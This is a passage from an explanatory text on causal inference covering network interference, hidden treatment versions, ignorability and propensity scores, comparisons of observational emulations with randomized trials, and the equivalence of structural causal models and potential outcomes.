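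Even if a coin flip decides every treatment, it does not give everyone the same chance of each exposure. A person with one friend has a 1/2 chance of having a treated friend, while a person with three friends has a 7/8 chance. Sociable people are therefore overrepresented among the exposed. Since the researcher knows the network and the lottery, they can calculate each unit's probability πᵢ(d) of exposure d, and weight the units by its inverse:

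Ŷ(d) = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ/πᵢ(d), summing over the units whose exposure was d.

This is called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It cannot estimate the effect of having a treated friend on people who have no friends, because their probability of that exposure is zero.

The mapping is an assumption and may be wrong. If friends of friends also matter, for example, two assignments can give a person the same recorded exposure but different outcomes, so "the outcome under exposure d" has no single value. Sävje (2021), in *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings*, observes that researchers use mappings for two separate purposes: to define the effects they want to estimate and to state what they assume about interference. A mapping can still define effects when the assumption about interference is wrong, if we redefine a unit's outcome under exposure d as its average outcome over all the assignments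 in the experiment that would give it that exposure. This equals the old definition if the mapping is correct.

The usual estimator can still recover the redefined effect in a large sample. The survey *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) describes two sets of conditions for this. Michael Leung's apply when the mapping depends only on treatments within a fixed distance in the network. Sävje's require, roughly, that the errors introduced by the wrong mapping not be strongly related across units. Sävje notes that this weak dependence is generally as untestable as the assumption that the mapping was right.

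A harder problem is whether the redefined effect is worth knowing. Suppose a researcher runs the coaching experiment in many markets, each with 20 people and ten vacancies, using a mapping that ignores everyone but the person coached. If the lottery coaches ten people in each market, they get all ten jobs and the effect is 100 percentage points. If it coaches 15, two-thirds of them get jobs and the effect is 67 points. Each number is correct for its own lottery, but a reader couldn't tell from either that coaching everybody would leave employment unchanged.

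*Exposure effects are not automatically useful for policymaking* (2024) supports this objection with a model in which every treated unit adds something to the outcomes of others at various distances in the network. The effect of treating everybody instead of nobody is the sum of the contributions from all distances. If treatments are independent, a mapping that counts only immediate friends leaves out the contributions from farther away, even if they make up most of the effect.

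*Design-based Estimation and Inference on Quantile Exposure Effect under General Interference* (2026) extends exposure mappings beyond averages by comparing quantiles of the outcome, such as the median or the 10th percentile, under different exposures. This would be useful if, for example, job coaching left average earnings unchanged but lowered the earnings of the poorest. The method requires that a unit's exposure depend only on treatments and connections in its neighborhood.

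### Experiments in a marketplace

Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, compare interference to the unhappy families in *Anna Karenina*: "each SUTVA violation violates SUTVA in its own way." Online marketplaces are one of their examples. Suppose a rental site adds videos to a random half of its listings. Each half had 50 bookings before, and afterwards the listings with videos get 60 and the rest get 40. The experiment shows a gain of 20 bookings, but the total is still 100 because customers only switched between properties.

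Randomizing customers instead would avoid this comparison between rival listings, but customers compete too, since only one of them can book a property on a given night. Following Bajari and colleagues (2023), Cinelli and colleagues describe a design that assigns treatment to customer-property pairs. Their example has 10 customers and 14 properties. For eight of the properties, a lottery picks five customers to get the extra information about all eight, and the other five customers get it about none of them. For the remaining six properties, a lottery picks three, and every customer gets the information about those three.

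As a result, five of the customers get the information about 11 of the 14 properties, and the other five get it about only three. Each property provides it to all the customers, half of them or none. The researcher can then see how outcomes change with the share of properties treated for each customer and the share of customers treated for each property. If videos only shift bookings from one property to another, properties with videos will do better than their rivals, but customers who see more videos will not make more bookings overall.

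### Interference on a graph

An ordinary causal graph has one treatment variable, A, and one outcome variable, Y, for a typical unit. It leaves out other units' treatments, so using it means assuming no interference. To represent interference, we can give each unit its own variables. An arrow from A₁ to Y₂ then means that the first unit's treatment may directly affect the second unit's outcome.

Such a graph can separate mechanisms that an exposure mapping combines. A vaccine may protect a neighbor only by keeping the vaccinated person healthy, which gives the chain A₁ → Y₁ → Y₂. Advice about vaccination may reach the neighbor whether or not the first person falls ill, which gives the direct arrow A₁ → Y₂. Because two neighbors can infect each other, the graph needs separate variables for each day or week to avoid a cycle.

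Graphs also help researchers choose covariates in observational studies. Suppose a friend's schooling, L₂, influences both whether the friend enrolls in training and what I earn, perhaps because educated friends hear about better jobs. Then A₂ ← L₂ → Y₁ is a back-door path, and estimating the effect of my friend's training on my earnings requires adjusting for my friend's schooling as well as my own. Potential-outcome notation can express the same requirement, but it is easier to overlook without a graph.

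None of this makes up for the shortage of data. A graph for 20 people may need 400 arrows from treatments to outcomes, and the equation for a single outcome can still give a different value for each of the 1,048,576 assignments. If everyone belongs to one connected network, the researcher observes that system only once. To learn anything from it, the researcher has to assume that people respond in similar ways to some summary of other people's treatments, which means choosing an exposure mapping. Cinelli and colleagues say the graphical literature on interference is mainly about identification, and they see much to gain from connecting it with work based on potential outcomes.

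### Hidden versions of a treatment

Hidden versions raise similar difficulties within a single unit. Ibeling and Icard (2023), in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, use the example of aspirin in doses of 300, 400, 500 and 600 mg. A researcher may merge these into one treatment, "took aspirin", if

Yᵢ(300) = Yᵢ(400) = Yᵢ(500) = Yᵢ(600) for every person i.

Each person's outcome must be the same under every dose. Equal average effects are not enough, since 300 mg might help some people and 600 mg others. Whether the condition holds also depends on the outcome being studied. All four doses might relieve the same headaches but irritate the stomach to different degrees, so they could be merged into one treatment for a study of headaches but not of side effects.

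If the condition fails, an average effect can still be meaningful. Suppose 40% of headaches go away without aspirin, 50% with 300 mg and 80% with 600 mg. In a randomized trial where half of the treated patients happen to take each dose, regardless of how they would respond, the average effect is 65 − 40 = 25 percentage points. In a country where everyone takes 600 mg it would be 40 points. VanderWeele and Hernan interpret the first number as the effect of giving everyone aspirin, with each person taking the dose they would have taken if assigned to aspirin. In their notation,

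E[Y(1, K(1))] − E[Y(0, K(0))],

where K(a) is the version a person would receive under treatment a.

This is often what a decision maker needs. A health service choosing between surgery and radiation cannot have its best surgeon perform every operation, so it needs to know how patients do with the surgeons available. But the claim that surgery is better than radiation then depends on how hospitals currently allocate surgeons. As VanderWeele and Hernan point out, some rarely used version of the inferior treatment might be better than every version of the superior one.

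Researchers can estimate this average without data on who received which version, but in an observational study they may need additional covariates. Suppose a patient's health plan, W, affects both whether they have surgery, A, and which surgeon operates, K, but has no other influence on survival, Y. W would not be a confounder if surgery had only one version, but with several versions it lies on the back-door path A ← W → K → Y, and the researcher must adjust for it. Randomizing the treatment removes this path.

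The effect on the treated is easier to estimate if the control condition has only one version. We already observe how treated people fared with the versions they received, so we only need to estimate how they would have fared without treatment. That does not require adjusting for W. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* (2026) applies this distinction to liver transplants. Donor livers vary in quality, but there is only one way to go without a transplant. An earlier method could therefore ignore the versions because it estimated the benefit for patients who had received a liver, but predicting the benefit for patients still waiting requires taking the versions into account.

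Researchers often create multiple versions of a treatment when they split a continuous variable in two. If "exercise" means at least 30 minutes a day, an intervention could have every inactive person exercise for exactly 30 minutes, or it could assign each of them a random amount drawn from what similar active people do. VanderWeele and Hernan show that these interventions can have different effects.

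They also analyze a study of 229 older adults in Chicago, with loneliness split at a score of 35. After adjustment for earlier loneliness, depression and other covariates, those above the cutoff later scored 2.44 points higher on a 60-point scale of depressive symptoms (95% interval 0.03 to 4.85). If there is no unmeasured confounding, this difference estimates the result of a trial that gives each person a random level of loneliness, above the cutoff in one group and below it in the other. The interpretation is precise, but nobody could run the trial, and loneliness has so many sources that it is hard to know whether the covariates include every cause it shares with depression. Epidemiologists have a similar dispute about the effect of obesity.

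### SUTVA as a choice of variables

Ibeling and Icard conclude from the aspirin example that, in general, the requirement of no hidden versions is a condition for replacing detailed variables with coarser ones. Whether it holds depends on how the researcher describes the treatment as well as on how the treatment works.

Consistency can fail for the same reason. Suppose Joe takes 600 mg of aspirin and his headache goes away, but it would have persisted if he had taken 300 mg. Consistency holds in a model with a separate value for each dose. Now suppose a coarser model merges the doses into A = 1, "took aspirin", and an intervention that sets A = 1 gives people 300 mg. Joe has A = 1 and no headache, yet his potential outcome under A = 1 is a headache, so consistency fails. Ibeling and Icard prove that every violation of the rules that potential outcomes obey in an SCM can arise from merging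 variables in this way.

Interference can also be described as merging different treatments into one. There are 1,048,576 ways to choose which of 20 people to coach, and 524,288 of them include the first person. Writing Y₁(1) merges all of these into one treatment, which is legitimate only if the first person's outcome is the same under each. An exposure mapping merges fewer of them. When SUTVA fails, researchers can therefore describe the treatment in more detail, by recording the dose, the surgeon or the number of treated neighbors. But each added detail leaves fewer units with the same treatment, and they often do not know which version a patient received.

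## What does ignorability assume, and how can it be checked?

SUTVA gives each unit a single Y(1) and a single Y(0), but we still have to learn about the missing one from other units. In an experiment, the lottery makes those other units comparable. Where nobody randomized the treatment, the usual substitute is ignorability, the assumption that treatment is independent of each potential outcome among units with the same covariates:

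A ⟂ Y(a) | L, for a = 0 and a = 1.

In the job-training example, ignorability allows enrollment to depend on schooling in any way. But among people with the same schooling, enrollment must be unrelated to what they would earn without the program or with it. Economists usually call this assumption unconfoundedness or selection on observables.

Strong ignorability, a term Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin introduced in 1983, requires treatment to be independent of Y(0) and Y(1) jointly, while ignorability requires only that it be independent of each separately. Suppose each patient's Y(0) and Y(1) are two separate coin flips, and a doctor treats exactly those patients whose flips agree. Half the patients with Y(0) = 1 get the treatment, as do half of those with Y(0) = 0, and the same is true of Y(1), so ignorability holds. Strong ignorability fails because we can infer from treatment that a patient's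 two outcomes are equal. Real assignment mechanisms rarely work this way, and estimating average effects requires only the weaker condition. An SCM with independent errors implies strong ignorability, as Cinelli and colleagues note, because given L, treatment depends only on e₂ and both potential outcomes depend only on e₃.

Rosenbaum and Rubin's definition also includes overlap, which means that every kind of unit has some chance of receiving each treatment:

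0 < P(A = 1 | L = l) < 1 for every l in the population.

The word "ignorable" comes from Rubin's 1976 work on missing data. He called the process that causes values to be missing ignorable if, roughly, the chance that a value is missing depends only on observed values. A Bayesian can then leave that process out of the analysis. Rubin extended the idea to treatments in a 1978 paper, and Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, trace the modern assumption to that paper. The older sense is broader because it lets assignment depend on outcomes already observed. For example, if a trial gives each new patient whichever drug has worked better so far, its assignment is ignorable in this sense.

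### Deriving the adjustment formula

The adjustment formula followed earlier from deleting an equation in an SCM. It also follows from ignorability, in three lines:

E[Y(a)] = Σₗ E[Y(a) | L = l] · P(L = l)

= Σₗ E[Y(a) | A = a, L = l] · P(L = l)

= Σₗ E[Y | A = a, L = l] · P(L = l).

The first line averages over the values of L and requires SUTVA only so that Y(a) has one value per unit. The second line uses ignorability, the assumption that, at a given L, the mean of Y(a) is the same among units with A = a as among all units. It also requires overlap, because otherwise there may be no units with A = a at some values of L. The third line uses consistency to replace Y(a) for those units with the observed outcome.

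Suppose 1,000 people could take a training course, and Y is 1 for those who later have a job.

| | Treated | Employed if treated | Untreated | Employed if untreated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree (400 people) | 300 | 70% | 100 | 60% | 0.10 |
| No degree (600 people) | 150 | 55% | 450 | 30% | 0.25 |

Overall, 65% of the treated and 35.5% of the untreated have jobs, a raw difference of about 0.30. If ignorability holds given L, the differences in the last column are average effects, and we can weight them by the size of each group:

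ATE = 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.19

ATT = (300 × 0.10 + 150 × 0.25)/450 = 0.15.

The ATT is smaller because two-thirds of the trainees have degrees and the course helps graduates less. The rest of the raw difference, about 0.15, arises because 50% of the trainees would have had jobs without the course, compared with 35.5% of those who didn't take it.

The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) needs weaker assumptions than the average effect for everyone. We observe Y(1) for everyone who was treated, so only Y(0) has to be independent of treatment, and only the treated need comparable untreated people.

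If all 400 graduates had enrolled, overlap would fail. The data would include no untrained graduates, so the employment rate of graduates without training could be anything from 0 to 100%. With the other figures unchanged, the ATE could be anywhere between 0.03 and 0.43. Researchers often respond by dropping people who have no counterparts in the other treatment group, which changes the estimand to an average over those who remain. Researchers can at least detect this problem in the data, although it becomes harder to avoid as the number of covariates grows.

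### Weighting and the propensity score

The same answer comes from a different calculation. The propensity score is the probability of treatment given the covariates,

e(L) = P(A = 1 | L).

It is 0.75 for people with a degree and 0.25 for people without one. In inverse-probability weighting, each treated person counts 1/e(L) times and each untreated person 1/(1 − e(L)) times. The 300 treated graduates have a weight of 4/3 and stand for 400 people, while the 150 treated people without a degree have a weight of 4 and stand for 600. The treated group now has the same mix as the whole population, and its employment rate is

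(400 × 0.70 + 600 × 0.55)/1,000 = 0.61.

The 100 untreated graduates (weight 4) and the 450 untreated people without a degree (weight 4/3) also stand for 400 and 600. Their rate is

(400 × 0.60 + 600 × 0.30)/1,000 = 0.42,

and the difference is again 0.19.

With ten yes-or-no covariates there would be 1,024 kinds of people, many of them too rare to compare. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that comparing people with the same propensity score is enough. Their theorem has two parts:

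1. Treatment is independent of L among units with the same e(L).
2. If strong ignorability holds given L, it also holds given e(L) alone.

For the first part, note that a unit's L determines its e(L), so P(A = 1 | L, e(L)) = e(L). If we know only the score, we average over the units that share it:

P(A = 1 | e(L)) = E[P(A = 1 | L) | e(L)] = E[e(L) | e(L)] = e(L).

The two probabilities are equal, so L adds nothing to what the score already tells us about treatment.

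The second part uses the same kind of averaging, this time with the potential outcomes included:

P(A = 1 | Y(0), Y(1), e(L)) = E[P(A = 1 | Y(0), Y(1), L) | Y(0), Y(1), e(L)].

By strong ignorability, the inner probability on the right is P(A = 1 | L), which is e(L). Its average among units with the same score is also e(L). The probability of treatment therefore does not depend on Y(0) or Y(1) once we know the score, and overlap carries over because e(L) lies strictly between 0 and 1. ∎

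Suppose people with a trade certificate but no degree also have a score of 0.75. We could pool them with the graduates, even if the two groups have very different job prospects, because each group would make up the same share of the pool's treated members as of its untreated members. The theorem guarantees balance only in L. If motivation affects enrollment and isn't in L, treated and untreated people with equal scores can still differ in motivation.

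In practice, researchers have to estimate the score, and the estimate may be wrong. Doubly robust methods combine it with a model m(L) of the average outcome among treated people with covariates L. One such estimator of E[Y(1)] is the average over everyone of

m(L) + A·(Y − m(L))/e(L),

which starts from the model's prediction and adds a weighted correction for its errors among the treated. Suppose we wrongly predict 0.65 for everyone in the example but use the right propensity scores. The correction is 0.4 × (0.70 − 0.65) + 0.6 × (0.55 − 0.65) = −0.04, which gives the right answer, 0.61. If instead the predictions are right and the scores are wrong, the errors average zero within each group, and we again get 0.61. But if we predict 0.65 for everyone and also give everyone a score of 0.45, the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 0.65. The method gives two chances to get a model right,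 but it still relies on ignorability.

### Can anyone judge ignorability?

No amount of data can confirm ignorability, because it concerns outcomes that nobody observed. In the example, it implies that 60% of the treated graduates would have had jobs without the course, the same share as among the untreated graduates. If the true figure were 70%, the course would have had no average effect on them, but every number in the table would be the same.

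Researchers therefore have to judge whether ignorability is plausible, and Pearl doubts that they can. *The Book of Why* gives an example in which they must judge whether employees' actual education is independent of the salary they would earn with only a high-school degree. Pearl finds this circular, calls it "quite a cognitive nightmare", and has yet to meet anyone who can explain ignorability in the language of the people who need to assess it.

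Imbens replies that economists have long thought in these terms. In models of choice based on Roy's, people decide whether to go to college by comparing two potential outcomes, what they would earn with college and what they would earn without it. Imbens also thinks the assumption is so familiar that researchers understand it from its name.

The reply is persuasive about the language, but the same models give economists a reason to doubt ignorability. If people enroll because they know they have a lot to gain, treatment depends on their potential outcomes unless L captures what they knew. This was the problem with the six trainees, for whom adjusting for schooling was not enough. Pearl's alternative is to draw a graph and ask whether anything outside L affects both treatment and outcome. That question is easier to put to someone who runs a training program, who may well know that motivated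 people both sign up and find jobs. But answering it still requires knowledge that isn't in the data. Choosing which variables to include in L is also a problem, because adjusting for some variables can create bias.

### Placebo outcomes and LaLonde's test

Researchers can check ignorability indirectly with a placebo outcome, which is one that the treatment cannot have affected, such as earnings before the program began. If treated and untreated people with the same covariates differ in their earlier earnings, they probably differ in other ways that matter for later earnings.

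The economist Robert LaLonde used this check in 1986, as part of a broader test of nonexperimental methods. The National Supported Work program had offered up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects, including former addicts, former prisoners and high-school dropouts. A lottery decided who got in, so LaLonde knew that the program had raised 1978 earnings by roughly $886 for men and $851 for women. He then replaced the experiment's control group with people from national surveys and tried to recover those figures with the statistical methods of the time.

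For men, the experiment had 297 trainees and 425 controls. One survey supplied 15,922 replacement controls and the other 2,490. These men were older, better educated and much more likely to be married than the trainees. In 1975 they earned an average of about $14,000 in the first survey and $19,000 in the second, compared with $3,000 for the trainees. LaLonde also constructed four smaller comparison groups that looked more like the trainees and applied seven regression methods. The estimates varied widely and were often large and negative, as if the training had harmed people. Standard tests of model fit did not identify the methods that came close to the truth. More elaborate models of who enrolls did somewhat better, but their estimates still varied widely. LaLonde concluded that existing evaluations of training programs might contain large and unknown biases.

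In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They took the men whose 1974 earnings were also known, including 185 trainees, and used propensity scores to find similar men in the surveys. Their estimates were close to this group's experimental benchmark of $1,794, the same figure as in Ding's analysis.

Imbens and Xu applied ten modern estimators to these data, adjusting for ten covariates. With the larger survey as the comparison group, the raw difference in earnings is −$8,497, but all the adjusted estimates are positive and several are close to $1,794. Imbens and Xu then improved overlap by dropping trainees without good counterparts and matching each of the remaining 164 to one survey member. The benchmark for this smaller group is $1,911, and the estimates cluster around it. If everyone's earnings are equally variable, cutting the comparison group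 from 15,922 survey members to 185 raises the standard error by only about 40%, because the small number of trainees already limits precision.

The success did not carry over to the other survey, where the full-sample estimates range from $4 to $2,420. After trimming, the benchmark is $306 and every estimate is negative, although the standard errors are too large to rule out chance. In LaLonde's original sample of men, which lacks data on 1974 earnings, most modern estimates are also negative and miss the benchmark.

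Even the successful comparison did less well when Imbens and Xu estimated the effect for each trainee's combination of covariates. The experimental estimates run from −$236 to $3,817, while those based on the full survey run from −$5,667 to $7,102. Large errors for different kinds of men apparently canceled out in the average.

The placebo test can reveal a problem even when the right answer is unknown. Imbens and Xu treated 1975 earnings as the outcome and adjusted for the other covariates. The estimated "effect" is close to zero with the experiment's own controls, but every method produces a large negative estimate with controls from either survey, even after trimming. The main analysis could still be sound, because it adjusts for 1975 earnings, which may themselves be the missing confounder. But a researcher without the experimental benchmark would have had little reason to trust the estimates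 near $1,794.

Placebo tests can also support ignorability. Imbens and Xu reanalyzed a survey of Massachusetts lottery players that compared people who won prizes of different sizes. Players who buy more tickets win more, and not everyone answered the survey, so the groups weren't necessarily comparable. But the data include six years of earnings before the win, which make unusually good covariates and placebo outcomes, and the tests strongly support ignorability.

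### How much confounding would it take?

Sensitivity analysis measures how far ignorability would have to fail to change the conclusion. Suppose treated and untreated people with the same L differ by at most δ in their average Y(0), and by at most δ in their average Y(1). Ignorability implies δ = 0.

Consider the people with a given L, a fraction e of whom are treated. The adjustment formula uses the treated people's average Y(1) for everyone. This is wrong by at most δ for the untreated, so the group's average is wrong by at most (1 − e)δ. Similarly, using the untreated people's average Y(0) for everyone produces an error of at most eδ. The error in the effect is therefore at most

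(1 − e)δ + eδ = δ,

and the ATE for the 1,000 people lies between 0.19 − δ and 0.19 + δ. The course must help on average unless δ is at least 0.19.

We can judge whether that is plausible by considering a specific confounder, such as motivation. Suppose 70% of trainees are highly motivated, compared with 40% of untreated people with the same schooling, and high motivation raises the chance of having a job by 20 percentage points with or without the course. Then δ is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the ATE falls to 0.13. Explaining away the whole effect would require something like a 50-point gap in motivation between the two groups and a 38-point effect of motivation on employment.

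We can compare any unmeasured confounder with the one we measured, having a degree. About 67% of trainees have a degree, against 18% of the others, and among the untreated, employment is 30 points higher for people with a degree. Multiplying the two gaps gives a head start of about 0.15 for the trainees. An unmeasured confounder would have to create a larger head start than that among people with the same schooling. This is possible, but a critic would need to say what the confounder might be.

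Jerome Cornfield and colleagues made a similar argument about smoking in 1959. Ronald Fisher had suggested that a gene might cause people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers, so to explain the whole difference, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. Few effects are large enough to make this argument as strong as it was for smoking.

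### Emulating a target trial

A study can also be biased when no covariates are missing. Suppose we call people "treated" if they fill a prescription within a year of diagnosis. Treated people must have survived long enough to fill it, and anyone who died before filling one counts as untreated, so even a useless drug will seem to prolong life. This error is called immortal time bias.

Target trial emulation is a way to avoid such mistakes. Researchers first write the protocol of the randomized trial they would like to run, including the eligibility criteria, treatments, start of follow-up, outcome and analysis. They then follow it as closely as they can in existing data. For example, each person should meet the eligibility criteria, start treatment and begin follow-up at the same time, as in a trial. Random assignment is the one part researchers cannot copy, so they adjust for covariates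 instead.

When the target trial is a real one, researchers can compare the observational results with the trial's. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports how RCT-DUPLICATE, a project funded partly by the U.S. Food and Drug Administration, did this for 32 drug trials. The team used claims from three U.S. insurance databases to compare people who had just started one drug with people who had just started another. They matched patients on propensity scores based on more than 100 characteristics and registered each protocol before looking at the effect on outcomes. They chose trials that seemed possible to emulate, so the sample is favorable to the method.

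The correlation between the trial and database results was 0.82. In 66% of pairs, the database estimate fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval. In 75%, the two estimates differed by less than 1.96 standard errors of their difference. Leaving out one or two unusual pairs could change the correlation to anything from 0.44 to 0.86.

In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio was 0.87, meaning that heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths occurred at 87% of the rate in the placebo group. The claims database gave 0.57 before adjustment and 0.82 after, so adjustment removed most of a large bias. It removed less of the bias for SAVOR-TIMI, another diabetes trial. That trial found no effect, with a ratio of 1.00, but the database gave 0.65 before adjustment and 0.81 after. Claims data contain no patients on placebo, so the team used people taking a much cheaper class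 of drugs instead. Those people were probably poorer, and claims data measure wealth badly, so ignorability seems to have failed.

Other disagreements may arise because the trial and the database study addressed different questions. In IMPACT, a trial of an inhaler for chronic lung disease, the ratio was 0.85, while the database gave 1.13. Patients in the trial had to stop their usual medication when they were assigned to a group, so the result mixed the effects of starting the new drug and stopping the old one. Patients in ordinary care rarely stop in this way. Among the 16 trials that the team could emulate most closely, the correlation was 0.93, compared with 0.53 for the other 16. The team made this division after seeing the results, which weakens the comparison. A follow-up, *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, attributes much of the disagreement to three features of the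 trials: treatment that began in hospital, the withdrawal of earlier medication, and effects that took a long time to appear.

As a kind of placebo test, the project's team also checked 35 control outcomes for which earlier research suggested what the result should be, and 83% came out as expected. But these checks were poor predictors of whether an emulation would match its trial. Most emulations that failed a check still matched their trials, while the emulation of IMPACT passed its check on pneumonia but produced a result far from the trial's.

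Predicting a trial's result is a harder test, because nobody can adjust the method to fit a known answer. Slides from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) list seven trials that the team emulated while they were still running. Six now have at least interim results. The figures are ratios of hazards, risks or odds.

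| Trial | Database, unadjusted | Database, adjusted | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAROLINA | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| GRADE | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| SEPRA | 1.49 | 1.30 | 1.16 |
| SOUL | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| PRONOUNCE | 1.70 | 1.35 | 1.28 |
| COBRRA-VTE | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Adjustment brought the estimate closer to the trial result in four cases, most notably SOUL. The adjusted estimates for GRADE and COBRRA-VTE still differ from the trial results by more than chance would easily explain. The agreement for PRONOUNCE means little, because that trial stopped early and its confidence interval runs from 0.59 to 2.79.

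Outside this project, agreement is weaker. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, compared 106 pairs of emulation and trial results from 49 studies and found a correlation of 0.58, rising to 0.83 among the 62 closest emulations. The database estimates were on average 3% lower than the trial results, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 17 of the 49 studies had publicly registered a protocol, so some researchers may have adjusted their methods after seeing the trial results. A small average difference can also hide large individual ones. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which covers 29 earlier reviews, found a median ratio of 0.92 between observational and trial estimates, but classed the difference as extreme in 43% of comparisons. Many of those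 observational studies were not designed to match a trial.

The RCT-DUPLICATE team proposes using such comparisons to calibrate new studies. Researchers would first emulate a completed trial, such as one of a blood thinner after hip replacement. If the results were close enough to the trial's, they would use the same data and methods to study the drug after knee replacement, and check whether their conclusion would still hold given an error like the one in the first comparison. This assumes that the error would be similar in both groups of patients, an assumption labeled untestable in the slides. It is more plausible for knee replacement patients than for patients who already have a blood clot and would otherwise take a different drug.

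## Are the two frameworks mathematically equivalent?

Pearl wrote of the two frameworks in his textbook *Causality* that "a theorem in one is a theorem in the other", a line Ibeling and Icard quote in their comparison of SCMs and potential outcomes. This is true of potential outcomes that come from an SCM, because they always obey certain algebraic rules. But Rubin's framework takes potential outcomes as its starting point, and its definitions don't require them to obey all of these rules.

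### Three rules for potential outcomes

David Galles and Pearl stated the rules in 1998. Below, w stands for any interventions already in place, possibly none.

**Effectiveness** means that A(a, w) = a, so if we set enrollment to 1, then enrollment is 1. People who are assigned to a course sometimes stay away. In that case the researcher has set only the offer of a place, and the model needs separate variables for the offer and for enrollment.

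**Composition** is the rule that if M(w) = m and Y(w) = y, then Y(w, m) = y. Forcing a variable to take the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. For example, if Alice had a degree, she would have two years of experience and a salary of $76,000. If we give her a degree and also fix her experience at two years, her salary is still $76,000. When no interventions are in place, composition is the same as consistency.

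**Reversibility** is the rule that if Y(w, m) = y and M(w, y) = m, then Y(w) = y. It concerns feedback between variables. In an example from Joseph Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2000), two variables can each be −1, 0 or 1 and follow the equations M = Y and Y = −M. Setting M to 0 makes Y = 0, and setting Y to 0 makes M = 0. Reversibility then implies that Y is 0 when nobody intervenes, which is correct because the only solution to the two equations is M = Y = 0.

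Reversibility can fail if the equations have several solutions. Suppose two friends each go to a party exactly when the other does. If we make either one go, the other goes too, so reversibility implies that both go when left alone. But they might both stay at home. If M and Y represent whether each friend goes, the equations M = Y and Y = M allow either outcome, so they do not determine what happens without an intervention. Halpern mentions that supply and demand, and populations of rabbits and wolves, may also have more than one equilibrium. The equivalence results below cover only SCMs whose equations have exactly one solution under every intervention.

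In a model without feedback, reversibility follows from composition. Suppose Y(w, m) = y and M(w, y) = m. Since there are no cycles, at least one of Y and M does not affect the other.

- If M does not affect Y, then Y(w) = Y(w, m) = y.
- If Y does not affect M, then M(w) = M(w, y) = m. Fixing M at m therefore leaves it where it would have been anyway, and by composition Y(w) = Y(w, m) = y. ∎

Halpern proved that these rules are complete. The result covers statements about a unit's potential outcomes that combine equalities such as Y(a) = y using "and", "or" and "not". If such a statement is true in every SCM with unique solutions, we can derive it from the three rules, ordinary logic and the requirement that each variable have exactly one value under each intervention, without referring to the structural equations. Galles and Pearl had already proved a similar result for models in which the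 causal order of the variables is known.

### Which Rubin models have an SCM?

Ibeling and Icard define a Rubin model as a set of units, each unit's share of the population, and a table of the units' potential outcomes. The table can be incomplete, like the one for the six trainees, which omits what unit 1 would have earned without finishing school. A full table gives the value of every variable under every combination of interventions. An SCM represents a Rubin model if it implies the same joint distribution for all the potential outcomes in the table.

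Their main result is that a Rubin model has such an SCM exactly when its table can be extended to a full one that satisfies composition and reversibility. They assume effectiveness throughout. Given an SCM, we can compute the missing entries, and the results will obey the rules. Given a full table that obeys them, we can read an equation for each variable from its values when all the others are fixed, with the unit's identity as the error term. Composition ensures that the values in the table solve these equations, and reversibility ensures that there is no other solution.

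A table can violate the rules if its variables are too coarse. Ibeling and Icard give an example with a treatment that can be 0, 1 or 2, which we can think of as a number of sleeping pills. Someone takes one pill and feels fine the next day (Y = 1). Two pills would have left them groggy (Y = 0). Making them groggy in some other way the next day would not change how many pills they had taken the night before:

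A = 1, Y = 1, Y(a = 2) = 0, A(y = 0) = 1.

This model has a simple SCM, in which A is always 1 unless someone intervenes, and Y is 0 only if A = 2. Now merge one and two pills into a single value, A′ = 1, meaning "took pills":

A′ = 1, Y = 1, Y(a′ = 1) = 0, A′(y = 0) = 1.

Composition fails because the person took pills and feels fine, but would be groggy if they took pills. Reversibility also fails. Setting A′ to 1 makes Y = 0, and setting Y to 0 leaves A′ at 1, so reversibility requires Y = 0 without any intervention, but Y is 1.

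This merger is possible only because the first table omits the outcome of making the person take exactly one pill. If we added Y(a = 1) = 1, the merged table would have to give Y(a′ = 1) both the values 0 and 1.

Any violation can arise in this way, because every Rubin model is a coarser description of one that has an SCM. To prove this, Ibeling and Icard give each variable a separate copy for each intervention in the table. Each copy takes the variable's usual value under its own intervention and is blank under the others. Composition and reversibility relate a variable's values under different interventions, but those values now belong to different copies, so they cannot conflict. Merging the copies by keeping whichever value is not blank gives back the original table.

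This construction works for any table, even a nonsensical one, so the theorem shows only that merged variables are always a possible explanation for violations, not that they cause the violations found in real research.

### A violation that the table does not show

Sometimes a table breaks none of the rules but still has no SCM, because every way of filling in the missing entries would break a rule. Ibeling and Icard give an example with an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only by affecting whether people get the treatment.

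Suppose a lottery offers job training to some people (Z = 1) and not to others (Z = 0). Let A be whether they enroll and Y be whether they later have a job. Compliers are people who would enroll if offered a place but not otherwise. Economists estimate the average effect of training on compliers by dividing the effect of the offer on employment by its effect on enrollment. They usually justify this ratio with two assumptions about potential outcomes. One is that nobody does the opposite of what the offer encourages. The other, the exclusion restriction, is that the offer makes no difference to employment once enrollment is fixed, so Y(a, z = 1) = Y(a, z = 0).

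The example has four types of people, and e can be any value from 0 to 1/4. The columns for Y(a, z) apply whether z is 0 or 1.

| Type | Share | A(z = 0) | A(z = 1) | Y(a = 0, z) | Y(a = 1, z) | Y(a = 0) | Y(a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 − e | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 − e | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | e | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | e | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

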